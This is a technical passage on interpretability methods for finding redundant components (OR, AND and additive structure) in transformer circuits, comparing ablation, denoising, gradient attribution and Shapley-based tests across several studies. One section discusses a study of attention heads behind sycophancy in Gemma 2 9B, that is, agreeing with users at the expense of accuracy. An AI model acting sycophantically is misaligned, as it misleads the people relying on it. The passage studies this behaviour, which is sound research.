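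Punzo and colleagues take this as evidence that the edges they found are necessary, but they don't claim to have ruled out every backup. A backup might appear only with a different objective or different prompts, or be spread over a much larger set of edges.

The second search also adds less evidence than it seems to. Ablating the top 20 edges had already reduced faithfulness to between 1.4% and 5.6%, almost the same range as the best circuits that search found. The search therefore started from a model that could barely do the task. To find a working circuit, it would have needed a subgraph that worked much better than the whole remaining model.

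A shared edge could also explain this failure. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the most important in these models. If the deleted edges included it, any backup that also depended on it would have stopped working before the new search began. These results are therefore evidence against a separate, compact second circuit, but much weaker evidence against backups for individual steps, like the ones for the name movers.

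### When a smaller circuit drops known backups

Making a circuit smaller can remove backups that researchers already know about. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trains a model to perform a behaviour with fewer edges. Each round cuts the lowest-ranked edges, then trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's output. The method keeps the cut only if task accuracy and general language performance stay within set limits.

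For IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced a circuit of 24 heads, compared with 61 for a circuit of similar accuracy in the unchanged model. The smaller circuit kept all three name movers but left out three of the eight documented backups, while the larger one left out only one. Senthil Kumar suggests that rankings computed on the intact model may give backups little weight. The OR gate predicts that backups will be left out, but training also changed the model, so the three missing heads may no longer act as backups.

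The condensed IOI circuits passed the complement test despite these omissions. Across the eight models in the study, deleting the circuits lowered median accuracy from 99% to 52%, close to chance, while deleting the same number of random edges lowered it only to 98%.

Senthil Kumar also removed the retained edges one at a time. Depending on the task, removal lowered accuracy by at least five percentage points for a median of only 2.5% to 15% of a circuit's edges. Single removals can't show whether the other edges are useless or redundant, or rule out a smaller circuit that works equally well.

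Senthil Kumar tested every subset of 19 condensed circuits, each with at most 13 edges, and found that 11 had no smaller subset that still worked. One of the others had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough. The smallest comparable circuit in the unchanged models had 68 edges, which was too many to test every subset.

Even this exhaustive check can't reveal a dropped backup, because it only identifies edges that the circuit doesn't need. If the circuit is small, though, trying every $K$ in Wang and colleagues' test is practical and could expose the omission.

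| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the circuit alone | missing AND and additive inputs | a missing OR input |
| Remove $K$ from circuit and model | a backup for the components in $K$ | a backup that no tested $K$ brings into play |
| Delete the circuit | a working route that shares no essential edge with it | missing AND inputs, and backups that depend on a deleted edge |
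| Delete the circuit and search again | a compact second circuit | the same backups, and widely spread ones |
| Remove the circuit's edges one at a time | edges that matter on their own | redundant edges inside the circuit, and anything outside it |

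## Using the corrupted run: restoring components and averaging gradients

Completeness tests can show that a circuit is missing components, but not which ones. Denoising can often identify them, since it finds both inputs of an OR gate. However, it can miss inputs to AND gates, and a circuit without those inputs can't do the task.

### Searching in both directions

Chen and colleagues therefore run two searches, one for a noising circuit and one for a denoising circuit. A noising circuit is a set of edges that keeps the model working when every other edge is corrupted. A denoising circuit is a set of edges that, if left corrupted, keeps the model broken even when every other edge is restored. An OR gate stays on if either input works, and stays off only if both are corrupted. An AND gate stays on only if both inputs work, so corrupting either one is enough to keep it off.

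In the denoising direction, ACDC starts from the corrupted run, restores one edge to its normal value, and measures how much the output changes. If the output barely changes, ACDC leaves the edge restored and removes it from the circuit. Otherwise, it returns the edge to its corrupted value and keeps the edge in the circuit. With an OR gate, restoring A's edge raises the output from 0 to 1, so ACDC keeps that edge. It then tests B's edge from the same starting point and keeps it too. In the earlier example with two parallel pathways, ACDC would keep all seven edges, because restoring any one of them lets the normal signal reach the output.

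Chen and colleagues make the two circuits equal in size and compare them:

- An edge that only the noising circuit contains gets the label AND.
- An edge that only the denoising circuit contains gets the label OR.
- An edge in both circuits gets the label additive.

They also combine the two searches to find a single circuit $H$ with all three kinds of edge. Let $P$ and $\tilde{P}$ be the model's outputs on the normal and corrupted prompts. Let $P_H$ be its output on the normal prompt with every edge outside $H$ corrupted, and $\tilde{P}_H$ its output on the corrupted prompt with every edge outside $H$ restored. The combined search minimises

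$$D(P\,\|\,P_H) + D(\tilde{P}\,\|\,\tilde{P}_H)$$

subject to a limit on the number of edges, where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs.

Chen and colleagues adapt three methods to this objective, each in a different way. ACDC adds up the extra divergence that an edge causes in each direction and deletes the edge only if the sum is below the threshold. EAP multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the sum of the gradients from the normal and corrupted runs. Edge Pruning could train one mask on the whole objective, but the two terms can conflict, so they train a separate mask for each term and average the two masks. Searching in both directions should roughly double the computation, which is still far less than testing combinations of edges would take.

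### Results in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested the combined search on IOI, continuing a range of years, and grammatical agreement. For each task, they compared circuits with 100 to 5,000 edges.

The first experiment on IOI tested whether the labels matched the edges' behaviour. Each trial removed one or two of a component's incoming edges with the same label, with 30 trials per component. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two. Removing two additive edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little.

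The result for OR edges is weaker evidence than it looks. The noising search had already discarded those edges, usually because removing them did little damage. An edge that does nothing would also pass this check, so the evidence that an OR edge matters has to come from the denoising search.

Deleting the combined circuits harmed performance more than deleting noising circuits of the same size. The gap was largest for EAP, which finds no OR inputs by noising. But the denoising half of the objective selects edges whose corruption keeps performance low, which is nearly what the deletion test measures, so the improvement is unsurprising.

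At equal sizes, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, except with EAP, where they were clearly more faithful. Both kinds were more faithful than circuits from denoising alone. The similar faithfulness with ACDC and Edge Pruning makes sense, because a faithful circuit needs one input from each OR gate, and these methods already find one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that similar faithfulness makes it hard to show that their circuits are better.

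The circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges that appeared in only one circuit of a pair (the Hamming distance). The table shows how much the combined search lowered the average distance on IOI.

| Method | 100 edges | 1,000 edges | 5,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 3.4 | 21.8 | 127 |
| EAP | 0.6 | 4.7 | 14.5 |
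| Edge Pruning | 8.4 | 89.6 | 509.5 |

The reductions are largest for the two methods that keep an arbitrary input of each OR gate, as one would expect if the combined search removed that arbitrary choice. However, Chen and colleagues report only the reductions, not the distances, so it isn't clear what share of the variation disappeared. For Edge Pruning, averaging two separately trained masks could reduce variation even in a model without OR gates, so averaging two noising masks would have been a useful control.

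The OR edges that ACDC found on IOI mostly fit the earlier pattern, where several heads with the same function feed one reader. For example, several induction heads fed an S-inhibition head, which steers the name movers away from the repeated name, and several S-inhibition heads fed a backup name mover. AND edges usually joined heads of different types. For instance, induction heads needed input from both heads that detect a repeated token and heads that attend to the previous token. The edges from the three name movers to the output came out as additive, which agrees with Gong and colleagues' finding that the damage from removing all three is about the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

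### Why some OR edges get the wrong label

The labelling rule has a problem with exact gates. Greedy noising doesn't miss an OR gate completely, since it keeps one of the inputs. Denoising keeps both. The input that noising kept is therefore in both circuits, and the rule labels it additive. The same happens to one input of each AND gate. If ACDC tests A before B, the results are:

| Gate | Noising keeps | Denoising keeps | Label for A | Label for B |
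|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | B | A and B | OR | additive |
| AND | A and B | B | AND | additive |
| Additive | A and B | A and B | additive | additive |

An OR gate with $k$ inputs would get $k - 1$ OR labels and one additive label. Edge Pruning has the same problem, because its noising mask also keeps one input. EAP avoids it because noising finds neither OR input and denoising finds both. EAP would therefore label OR gates best, even though it does worst on them with noising alone.

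Chen and colleagues' preprint doesn't address this, although it states both that greedy noising keeps one OR edge and that edges in both circuits are additive. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, repeat the rule unchanged and apply it with Edge Pruning to Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They turn the labels into logical statements to count conflicts between the circuits for two tasks. In the circuit for the ability they want to retain, they treat additive edges as AND edges. An OR edge mislabelled as additive would then look indispensable even though another edge could replace it, which could create a false conflict.

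The combined version of ACDC suggests a way around the problem, though it would need testing. For an exact OR gate with inputs A and B, A's edge adds 0 in the noising direction and 1 in the denoising direction, so the search keeps it. B's edge then gets the same two values because A is still in place. AND edges get 1 and 0, and additive edges get 0.5 and 0.5. These two values could be used to label each edge as OR, AND or additive, without comparing two separately pruned circuits.

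The labels also depend on the circuits' sizes. Chen and colleagues fixed an IOI noising circuit at 100 edges and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. Many additive edges were mislabeled as AND when the denoising circuit was much smaller, and as OR when it was much larger. The errors were acceptably low when the sizes were about equal, so the researchers matched sizes throughout.

Matching the sizes of the noising and denoising circuits isn't always right. For a behaviour with ten two-input OR gates, five additive edges and no AND gates, greedy noising should keep 15 edges and denoising 25. Matching both circuits at 15 edges would leave out ten that denoising should find, while matching them at 25 would add ten unneeded edges to the noising circuit. If the two circuits are exactly the same size, the number of edges found only by noising must also equal the number found only by denoising.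 Chen and colleagues report nearly equal numbers of AND and OR edges for ACDC, but this could be a result of the matching rather than a property of GPT-2 small.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend corrupted prompts that differ only slightly from the clean ones, partly because denoising is otherwise insensitive. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising and denoising rank heads almost identically when the corruption only swaps the names. A small corruption may therefore make the behaviour easier to restore but hide the difference between noising and denoising that identifies an OR edge.

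### Why denoising can miss a dormant backup

Denoising should work better for parallel copies than for dormant backups, though this is inferred from how the intervention works and has not been shown by experiment. Restoring a component gives it its value from the normal run. That value is enough to bring the behaviour back if the component is a parallel copy, but it contributes little if the component is a dormant backup.

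For example, suppose a primary component writes $p$, which is 1 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted run. A backup writes

$$b = 0.7\,s\,(1 - p),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the backup receives the information it needs and 0 otherwise. The output is $p + b$. In the normal run, $p = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the output is 1. Removing the primary lets the backup write 0.7, so the damage is only 0.3. Removing the backup does no damage, and removing both does damage of 1. In the corrupted run, restoring the backup's output means setting it to 0, which changes nothing. Noising and denoising both miss it.

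The earlier identity, in which the damage from removing one input plus the recovery from restoring the other equals the joint damage, does not apply here. It assumes that each component has only two values, one normal and one corrupted. The backup has a third value, 0.7, which appears only when the primary is gone and the backup can respond.

Restoring an edge into the backup can work better than restoring the backup's output. In the example, setting $s$ to 1 for the backup alone makes it write 0.7, because the primary is still corrupted. This works only if that edge carries all the input the backup depends on. This effect may help explain why Chen and colleagues found OR edges from S-inhibition heads into the backup name movers.

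The backups in GPT-2 small are only partly dormant. Restoring their normal outputs would supply about a third of what they contribute once the name movers are removed, so denoising can reveal some of them. This fits Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that four backups had negative interactions, meaning that restoring each one had a larger effect than removing it.

Gong and colleagues' impossibility proof doesn't rule out denoising, because it covers only scores measured in the intact model. In their construction, the backup is fully active in the normal run, so restoring it while the primary is removed would recover the whole effect. In this respect, their backup resembles a parallel copy more than the backup in the example above.

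### Averaging the gradient between the two runs

The gradient in the normal run is zero for both inputs of the ReLU OR gate because the gate's response is flat there. The gradient in the corrupted run is 1. Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient along the straight line between the two. If $x'$ is the corrupted input and $x$ the normal one, input $i$ gets the credit

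$$(x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the method with the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which is the OR gate with a single input. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so a gradient score would give no credit to the only input.

With two inputs, both equal $\alpha$ along the line and the gate computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2\alpha)$. Its slope with respect to either input is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. The average is 0.5, so each input gets a credit of 0.5. The other gates give the same answer:

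| Score for each input | OR | AND | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient in the normal run | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the two, as in combined EAP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients therefore identify the inputs of all three gates but can't distinguish between the gates. The credits always add up to the total change in the output, and interchangeable inputs with equal values get equal credit, so each of $k$ sufficient inputs gets $1/k$ of the total. A fixed cutoff can still discard all of them, even though restoring any one of them recovers the full effect.

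Averaging gradients can miss a redundant component when the inputs are unequal. Suppose C outputs the larger of its two inputs, and A sends 0.9 while B sends 0.7. A is larger at every point along the line, so it gets all the credit and B gets none, even though restoring B alone would recover 0.7.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied this idea to edges and called the result EAP-IG. They blend the embeddings of the normal and corrupted prompts in $m$ steps, run the model on each blend and average the gradients. Suppose the sending component outputs $a$ on the normal prompt and $\tilde{a}$ on the corrupted one, and $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiving component's input on blend $k$. The edge between them then scores

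$$(\tilde{a} - a)\cdot\frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_m}{m}.$$

Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which makes the gradient part about five times as expensive as in EAP.

Five steps can be too few for heavily redundant components. The steps fall at blends of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If A and B grow in proportion to the blend, the OR gate still responds to changes in them at the first two steps, so each input scores 0.4. With six sufficient inputs, their total is already 1.2 at the first step, so the gate is flat at all five steps and every input scores 0 again, although the exact integral would give each one-sixth. Dormant backups are a separate problem, because the score multiplies the average gradient by the change in the sender's output, which is small for a component that does little in either run.

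Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and actual single-edge patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task when both used the task's own metric. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. On naming categories, such as "gems" for "diamonds", EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit by 2,000 edges, while EAP's was about halfway to full faithfulness.

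It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from redundancy. On the agreement task, EAP gave too little weight to an essential edge, the one from the input to the first MLP layer. On IOI, the task with the best-documented redundancy, EAP-IG did no better than EAP when both used the logit margin. Both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from single-edge patching quickly passed 0.8. Hanna and colleagues also say they couldn't establish whether their circuits were complete.

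### When effects cancel

Gradients can also be too small because a component's effects cancel. Suppose a head adds 1 to the margin directly, and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.95. The total effect is 0.05, and a small error in estimating the response could make the total look like zero.

Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, part of AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching. GradDrop calculates gradients once for each layer, each time blocking those that pass through that layer. It then adds up the absolute scores and divides by $L - 1$, where $L$ is the number of layers. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that responds gives the head a score of 1, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.05. The final score is $1.5/11$, or about 0.14, nearly three times the original.

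GradDrop therefore helps find a component whose effect later layers hide, but it doesn't directly raise the score of a dormant backup. It also doesn't help find parallel copies that feed a flat ReLU gate, because the gradient through the gate is zero whichever other layer is blocked.

On a prompt asking for Barcelona's country, GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of the three neurons in Pythia-12B that ordinary attribution patching had underrated most. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, a sign of strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused its low ranking, the cancellation must have had another source. The benefit shrank when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to vary between prompts. They also judged the method by how well it found components with large single-patching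 effects, so finding exact duplicates would not have improved its results.

Redundancy can also occur inside a single attention head. A head assigns a score to each earlier token, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on tokens with values of 1, 1 and 0. Ablating the score of either of the first two tokens shifts its weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The researchers call this compensation attention self-repair. Ablating both scores changes the output.

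If $s_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $g_j$ is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, the gradient for the score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

Tokens with the same value have the same $g$, so their terms cancel. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and the same three values, the gradient for the first score is only $0.49 \times 0.02 = 0.0098$. AtP\* recalculates the softmax after changing one query or key, which corrects errors from saturated attention. But if the change affects only one of the two scores, the true effect and the corrected estimate are both small.

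Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), tries to estimate the effect of changing several scores together. It flattens the attention weights during the gradient calculation by raising the softmax temperature to 2. In the example, the weights become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the product rises from 0.0098 to 0.042, leaving aside a constant factor. GIM also holds the LayerNorm scale fixed, which removes the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda identified. Where two inputs multiply each other, it halves the gradients to avoid counting the same change twice.

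Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they examined, averaging between 65 and 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. They selected cases where the important tokens had nearly equal gradients, so some excess over the sum was likely. The counts still suggest that OR structure between tokens is common, though they don't show that whole heads duplicate each other.

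On a benchmark covering four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, GIM's circuits averaged a performance score of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. This score is higher when a circuit does the task better, and it can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that oppose the right answer. GIM was comparable to EAP-IG on a second measure, where any departure from the full model's behaviour worsens the result. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at telling helpful components from harmful ones. That would raise the first score even if GIM found no more redundant components.

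The softmax correction also seems to matter less than the other two. Edin and colleagues tested each part of GIM on the simpler task of identifying important words in the input. For Gemma-2 2B on yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.59 on a measure of how much the prediction worsens without the highest-ranked words. The score fell to 0.53 without the softmax correction, 0.37 without the fixed LayerNorm scale and 0.09 without the halving. The softmax correction assumes that a change will affect all the interacting attention scores at once, which Edin and colleagues describe as naive. If an upstream component influences only one of the scores, its real effect is small, and GIM will overstate it.

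## Removing components in pairs and larger groups

The most direct way to find out whether two components can replace each other is to remove both. This takes four runs of each prompt: one with nothing removed, one without A, one without B and one without either. If $\delta_A$, $\delta_B$ and $\delta_{AB}$ are the damages, the interaction is

$$I_{AB} = \delta_{AB} - \delta_A - \delta_B.$$

Statisticians call this a factorial design because it tests every combination of the factors. The interaction is 1 for the OR gate, −1 for the AND gate and 0 for the additive one. Since $\delta_{AB} - \delta_A$ is the damage from removing B once A is gone, the interaction is how much more B matters without A. The same holds with A and B swapped.

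Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same formula for pairs of heads. Because it combines damages, OR structure gives a positive value. OR structure gave −1 in their comparison between one component and the rest of the model because the formula there combines outputs.

The interaction is noisier than a single damage because it depends on four measurements. If their errors were independent and of the same size, the interaction's error would be twice that of one measurement. Using the same prompts and replacement values in all four runs lets many of these errors cancel. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove that sharing replacement values makes the estimate less noisy as long as the results of runs that differ by one component are correlated strongly enough.

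### Three components

The formula that Gong and colleagues use to split joint damage is the inclusion–exclusion (or Möbius) formula. With three components it gives

$$I_{ABC} = \delta_{ABC} - \delta_{AB} - \delta_{AC} - \delta_{BC} + \delta_A + \delta_B + \delta_C.$$

The joint damage is then the sum of the single damages, the pair interactions and the three-way interaction. The table shows this sum for three inputs that are each sufficient alone, three inputs of 0.8 with a cap of 1, and three inputs that are all necessary.

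| | OR | Inputs of 0.8 | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from removing one | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Damage from removing two | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Damage from removing all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction of each pair | 0 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Three-way interaction | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Joint damage minus the three single damages | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Partial copies are easier to find than exact ones, because each pair already shows a small interaction.

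The three-way interaction is 1 for both OR and AND, so its sign can't distinguish them. They can be distinguished by the pair interactions or by comparing the joint damage with the sum of the single damages, as in the last row.

### Averaging over every combination

Shapley values, which come from game theory, turn all these combinations into one score per component. A component's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when all components are removed and then restored one at a time, taken over all possible orders.

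In a two-input OR gate, input A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5, as is B's. If any one of $k$ inputs is sufficient, each has a Shapley value of $1/k$.

Shapley values can find components that integrated gradients miss. In the earlier example where C outputs the larger of 0.9 from A and 0.7 from B, integrated gradients gave B a score of zero. B's Shapley value is 0.35, the average of the 0.7 it contributes when added before A and the zero it contributes when added after. Shapley values can also find a dormant backup if the model recomputes the backup's output in each run. If the backup can recover 0.7 of the behaviour without the primary component, its Shapley value is also 0.35.

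However, each input of an AND gate or the additive gate also gets 0.5. Aghilar and colleagues therefore record three numbers for each component: its smallest gain in any context, its gain when restored alone, and its largest gain. They define uniqueness as the smallest gain, redundancy as the gain alone minus the smallest gain, and synergy as the largest gain minus the gain alone.

| Score for each input | OR | AND | Additive |
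|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uniqueness | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Redundancy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Synergy | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Giving each pair a single score doesn't solve the problem either. Aghilar and colleagues consider the exclusive-or of three random bits, which is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. Knowing two of the bits doesn't help predict the output. They show that some standard pair scores are zero in this case, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of 1/4 or −1/4.

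### The cost of testing combinations

Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small on 100 prompts takes about a million runs, which is manageable. Testing all 487,344 triples takes about 49 million. Testing pairs of edges takes many more, since 32,000 edges form about 512 million pairs. At 1,000 runs a second, testing all of these on one prompt would take about six days.

Larger groups soon become too numerous to test exhaustively. There are roughly $9 \times 10^{15}$ ways to choose eleven heads out of 144, so researchers could find the excess damage from removing eleven name-moving heads only because they already had a good idea of which heads to remove.

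Grouping components by function is the shortcut that takes the least compute. If a researcher sorts the heads into five groups and removes each group as a unit, there are only 32 combinations. But the groups must separate a component from its backup, because redundancy within a group doesn't appear as an interaction between groups.

Researchers can remove random groups without knowing the components' functions in advance. A set of ten heads contains 45 pairs, so about 229 random sets would include any particular pair once on average. If removing a set does more damage than expected, the researcher can split it to find out why. But a head that is essential on its own can hide redundancy among the others. Sampling also makes Aghilar and colleagues' scores overestimate a component's uniqueness and underestimate its redundancy if it misses the context where the component helps least.

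A shortlist is useful only if the score used to build it is reliable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest using their single-component interaction scores to guide the search for groups, but these scores would have been a poor guide to the backups in GPT-2 small. Head L10H2 scored only −0.07 although it responds strongly to the loss of the name movers, while the three unresponsive backups mentioned earlier had clearly negative scores. When a primary set is already known, removing it and testing every other component once takes far less computation, as the next section explains.

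### Less damage than the sum is not the OR signature

OR structure produces superadditive damage and AND structure produces subadditive damage. Yet several papers from 2026 describe subadditive damage as redundancy.

The confusion may arise because the signs reverse when researchers restore components instead of removing them. Restoring either input of a corrupted OR gate recovers the full output, so restoring both recovers less than the sum of the separate recoveries. A subadditive effect is therefore a sign of redundancy in restoration, but not in ablation. Subadditive damage means that two removals destroy some of the same performance, which also happens when both components are necessary for it.

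#### The jet tagger

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer with 16 attention heads to recognise jets (sprays of particles) that come from top quarks. They selected six important heads and removed each of the 15 possible pairs by setting the heads' outputs to zero. They measured damage as the fall in the logit for "top quark" relative to the alternative. Removing the two selected heads in the first layer together caused damage of 0.732, while the damages from removing each one alone added up to 2.244. Rai and Ganguly call this the strongest redundancy in the circuit, and note that the two heads' average outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.92.

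The sums for the different pairs imply that removing each of these heads alone does damage of about 1.51 and 0.73. The heads don't fit an OR gate, because both numbers would then be small. They don't fit an AND gate either, because removing both inputs should do at least as much damage as removing one, and here removing the second head undoes about half the damage from removing the first.

In all four pairs of heads that share a layer, the joint damage equals the smaller of the two single damages, up to rounding. A simple explanation is a software error in which masking the second head in a layer unmasked the first. The published numbers fit this explanation but don't prove it. A model could also behave this way if each head became harmful without its partner, but such an exact match in every pair would be surprising.

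The pairs from different layers look more normal. Removing the main first-layer head together with one of the second-layer heads it feeds did 2.570 of damage, less than the 3.011 sum of their separate damages, as one would expect from two steps in a chain. A different test gives better evidence for redundancy. Rai and Ganguly tried 200 random sets of six heads, removing the other ten heads each time. Eight of the sets did at least as well as the circuit they had identified, so quite different sets of heads can do the task.

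#### The sycophancy heads

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in Gemma 2 9B. They prompted the model to play agreeable characters and used KL divergence to measure how much removing heads changed its next-token prediction. Removing L22H9 and L22H3 together caused a change of 0.032, compared with a total of 0.018 when they were removed separately, so Jain and colleagues call the pair synergistic. For L22H10 and L22H11, which they call strongly redundant, the change was 0.004 together and 0.019 separately. By the arithmetic of the gates, these labels should be swapped, because removing redundant heads together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone.

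Even the corrected labels are doubtful, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits when that change is small. Suppose two heads add to the logits, and removing either one gives a divergence of 1. If they push the logits in the same direction, removing both doubles the change and gives a divergence of 4, twice the sum of the individual divergences, but if they push in opposite directions, the changes cancel and the divergence is 0. Two additive heads could therefore produce the first pair's ratio of 1.74, and the second pair's low ratio could come from heads that partly oppose each other.

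The results for larger groups were equally mixed. Removing six heads together did between 17% and 24% of the total damage from removing them one at a time, depending on the character, while removing ten did between 96% and 148%. Repeating the tests with a logit margin would help show whether any of these heads replace each other.

#### The single-cell model

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. He removed features, which are directions in the model's activations found by a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to split activations into a few active parts). He chose eight sets of three features, mostly from the same biological pathway, and tested all seven ways of removing one, two or three features from each set. The joint effect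 on later features averaged 0.74 of the sum of their separate effects for pairs and 0.59 for triples from the same pathway.

Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are involved, but AND structure also produces a falling ratio. If every feature is necessary, removing two together does half the sum of the damage from removing each alone, and removing three does a third. The observed ratios lie between those values and 1, the ratio for additive features. He also found that removing the third feature after the other two usually added almost nothing, whereas in a three-input OR gate the third removal does all the damage.

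Each set took its features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so some may be successive steps of the same computation. Removing an early step would then reduce what the later ones contribute. Cohen's $d$ could also lower the ratio, because it divides the average change by the spread of the values. If the spread grows with the change, two additive effects can produce less than twice the score of one.

Only 0.14% of the affected later features responded superadditively, which is evidence against OR gates among the features Kendiukhov tested. He takes it as evidence that the model has no gates that need several of these features at once, but such AND gates would produce the subadditive effects he found.

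### Interactions between heads with known roles

GPT-2 small is better for checking the signs, because researchers already know roughly what many of the IOI heads do. For example, S-inhibition heads depend on earlier heads that locate the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed each of the 36 pairs made up of an S-inhibition head and one of these earlier heads. Every interaction was negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, as expected from an AND structure.

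Some backups had positive interactions with the name movers. The effect of removing L11H2 changed most, from raising the margin by 0.36 in the intact model to lowering it by 0.24 after the name movers were removed. L10H6 and L11H9 showed the same pattern more weakly, with their effects growing by 0.10 and 0.07.

However, a positive interaction doesn't always mean that one head can replace another. Removing the negative name mover L10H7 raised the margin by 1.25 in the intact model and by 0.62 after the removal of L8H6, an S-inhibition head. The interaction is 0.63 because L10H7 lowers the margin in both cases, but by less without L8H6. To support a claim of redundancy, a researcher should also check that removing the suspected backup does more harm once the primary component is gone.

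Interactions between large groups can be even harder to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the margin by 4.75 on average, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The second drop was smaller on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs. Removing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the margin by 1.44, so the interaction between the two groups was about −2.5. The outside heads help when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is removed. This differs from a simple AND gate, where removing one input would make the other useless but not harmful.

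### Every combination of ten heads

Aghilar and colleagues ran a complete factorial experiment on ten of the IOI heads: three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, and one head each of the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token types. They tested all 1,024 combinations of keeping each head or replacing it with its average, on five sets of prompts.

They report that ordinary patching barely detects L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11, but that these heads contribute through their interactions. Their unusual baseline measures what a head adds when the other nine are ablated, while ordinary single ablation removes a head from the intact model. Restoring a single head in this way misses inputs to AND gates, whereas ordinary ablation misses inputs to OR gates, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary ablation would overlook these heads.

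For example, restoring L10H0 alone lowered the margin by 0.24, but restoring it in its best context raised the margin by 0.78. A name mover like L10H0 depends on other heads to determine which name it copies, so it makes sense that restoring it alone doesn't help.

For each pair, Aghilar and colleagues recorded the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy across all 256 settings of the other eight heads. These scores measure the effect of restoring heads, so redundancy has the sign expected of an OR gate.

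| Roles of the two heads | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The clearest redundancy is between the duplicate-token head and the induction head, which both help to detect the repeated name. Heads at successive steps mostly show synergy, which matches the negative interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found. Pairs of name movers and pairs of S-inhibition heads both show more synergy than redundancy in the paper's figures, although one summary in the paper describes pairs with the same role as mainly redundant. Noise can inflate both columns because each score is the most extreme of 256 values.

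The ten heads include none of the eight documented backups, so those backups stayed active in all 1,024 runs. Although the experiment tested every combination of the ten heads, it couldn't test whether the name movers and their backups replace each other.

### A group found from the weights

Researchers can use a model's weights to choose groups before running any ablations. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how closely the directions each head writes to match the directions later heads read from. Wang then linked the heads that matched most closely and used a standard clustering algorithm to divide them into communities. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contained all five main induction heads.

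To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can predict only the second block, by copying the first, so the difference in prediction loss between the blocks measures how well it copies. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of this difference.

The results for smaller groups show a striking case of superadditive damage:

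- Removing L4H11, a head that attends to the previous token, destroyed 1.9%.
- Removing the 24 other heads outside the main five destroyed 13.5%.
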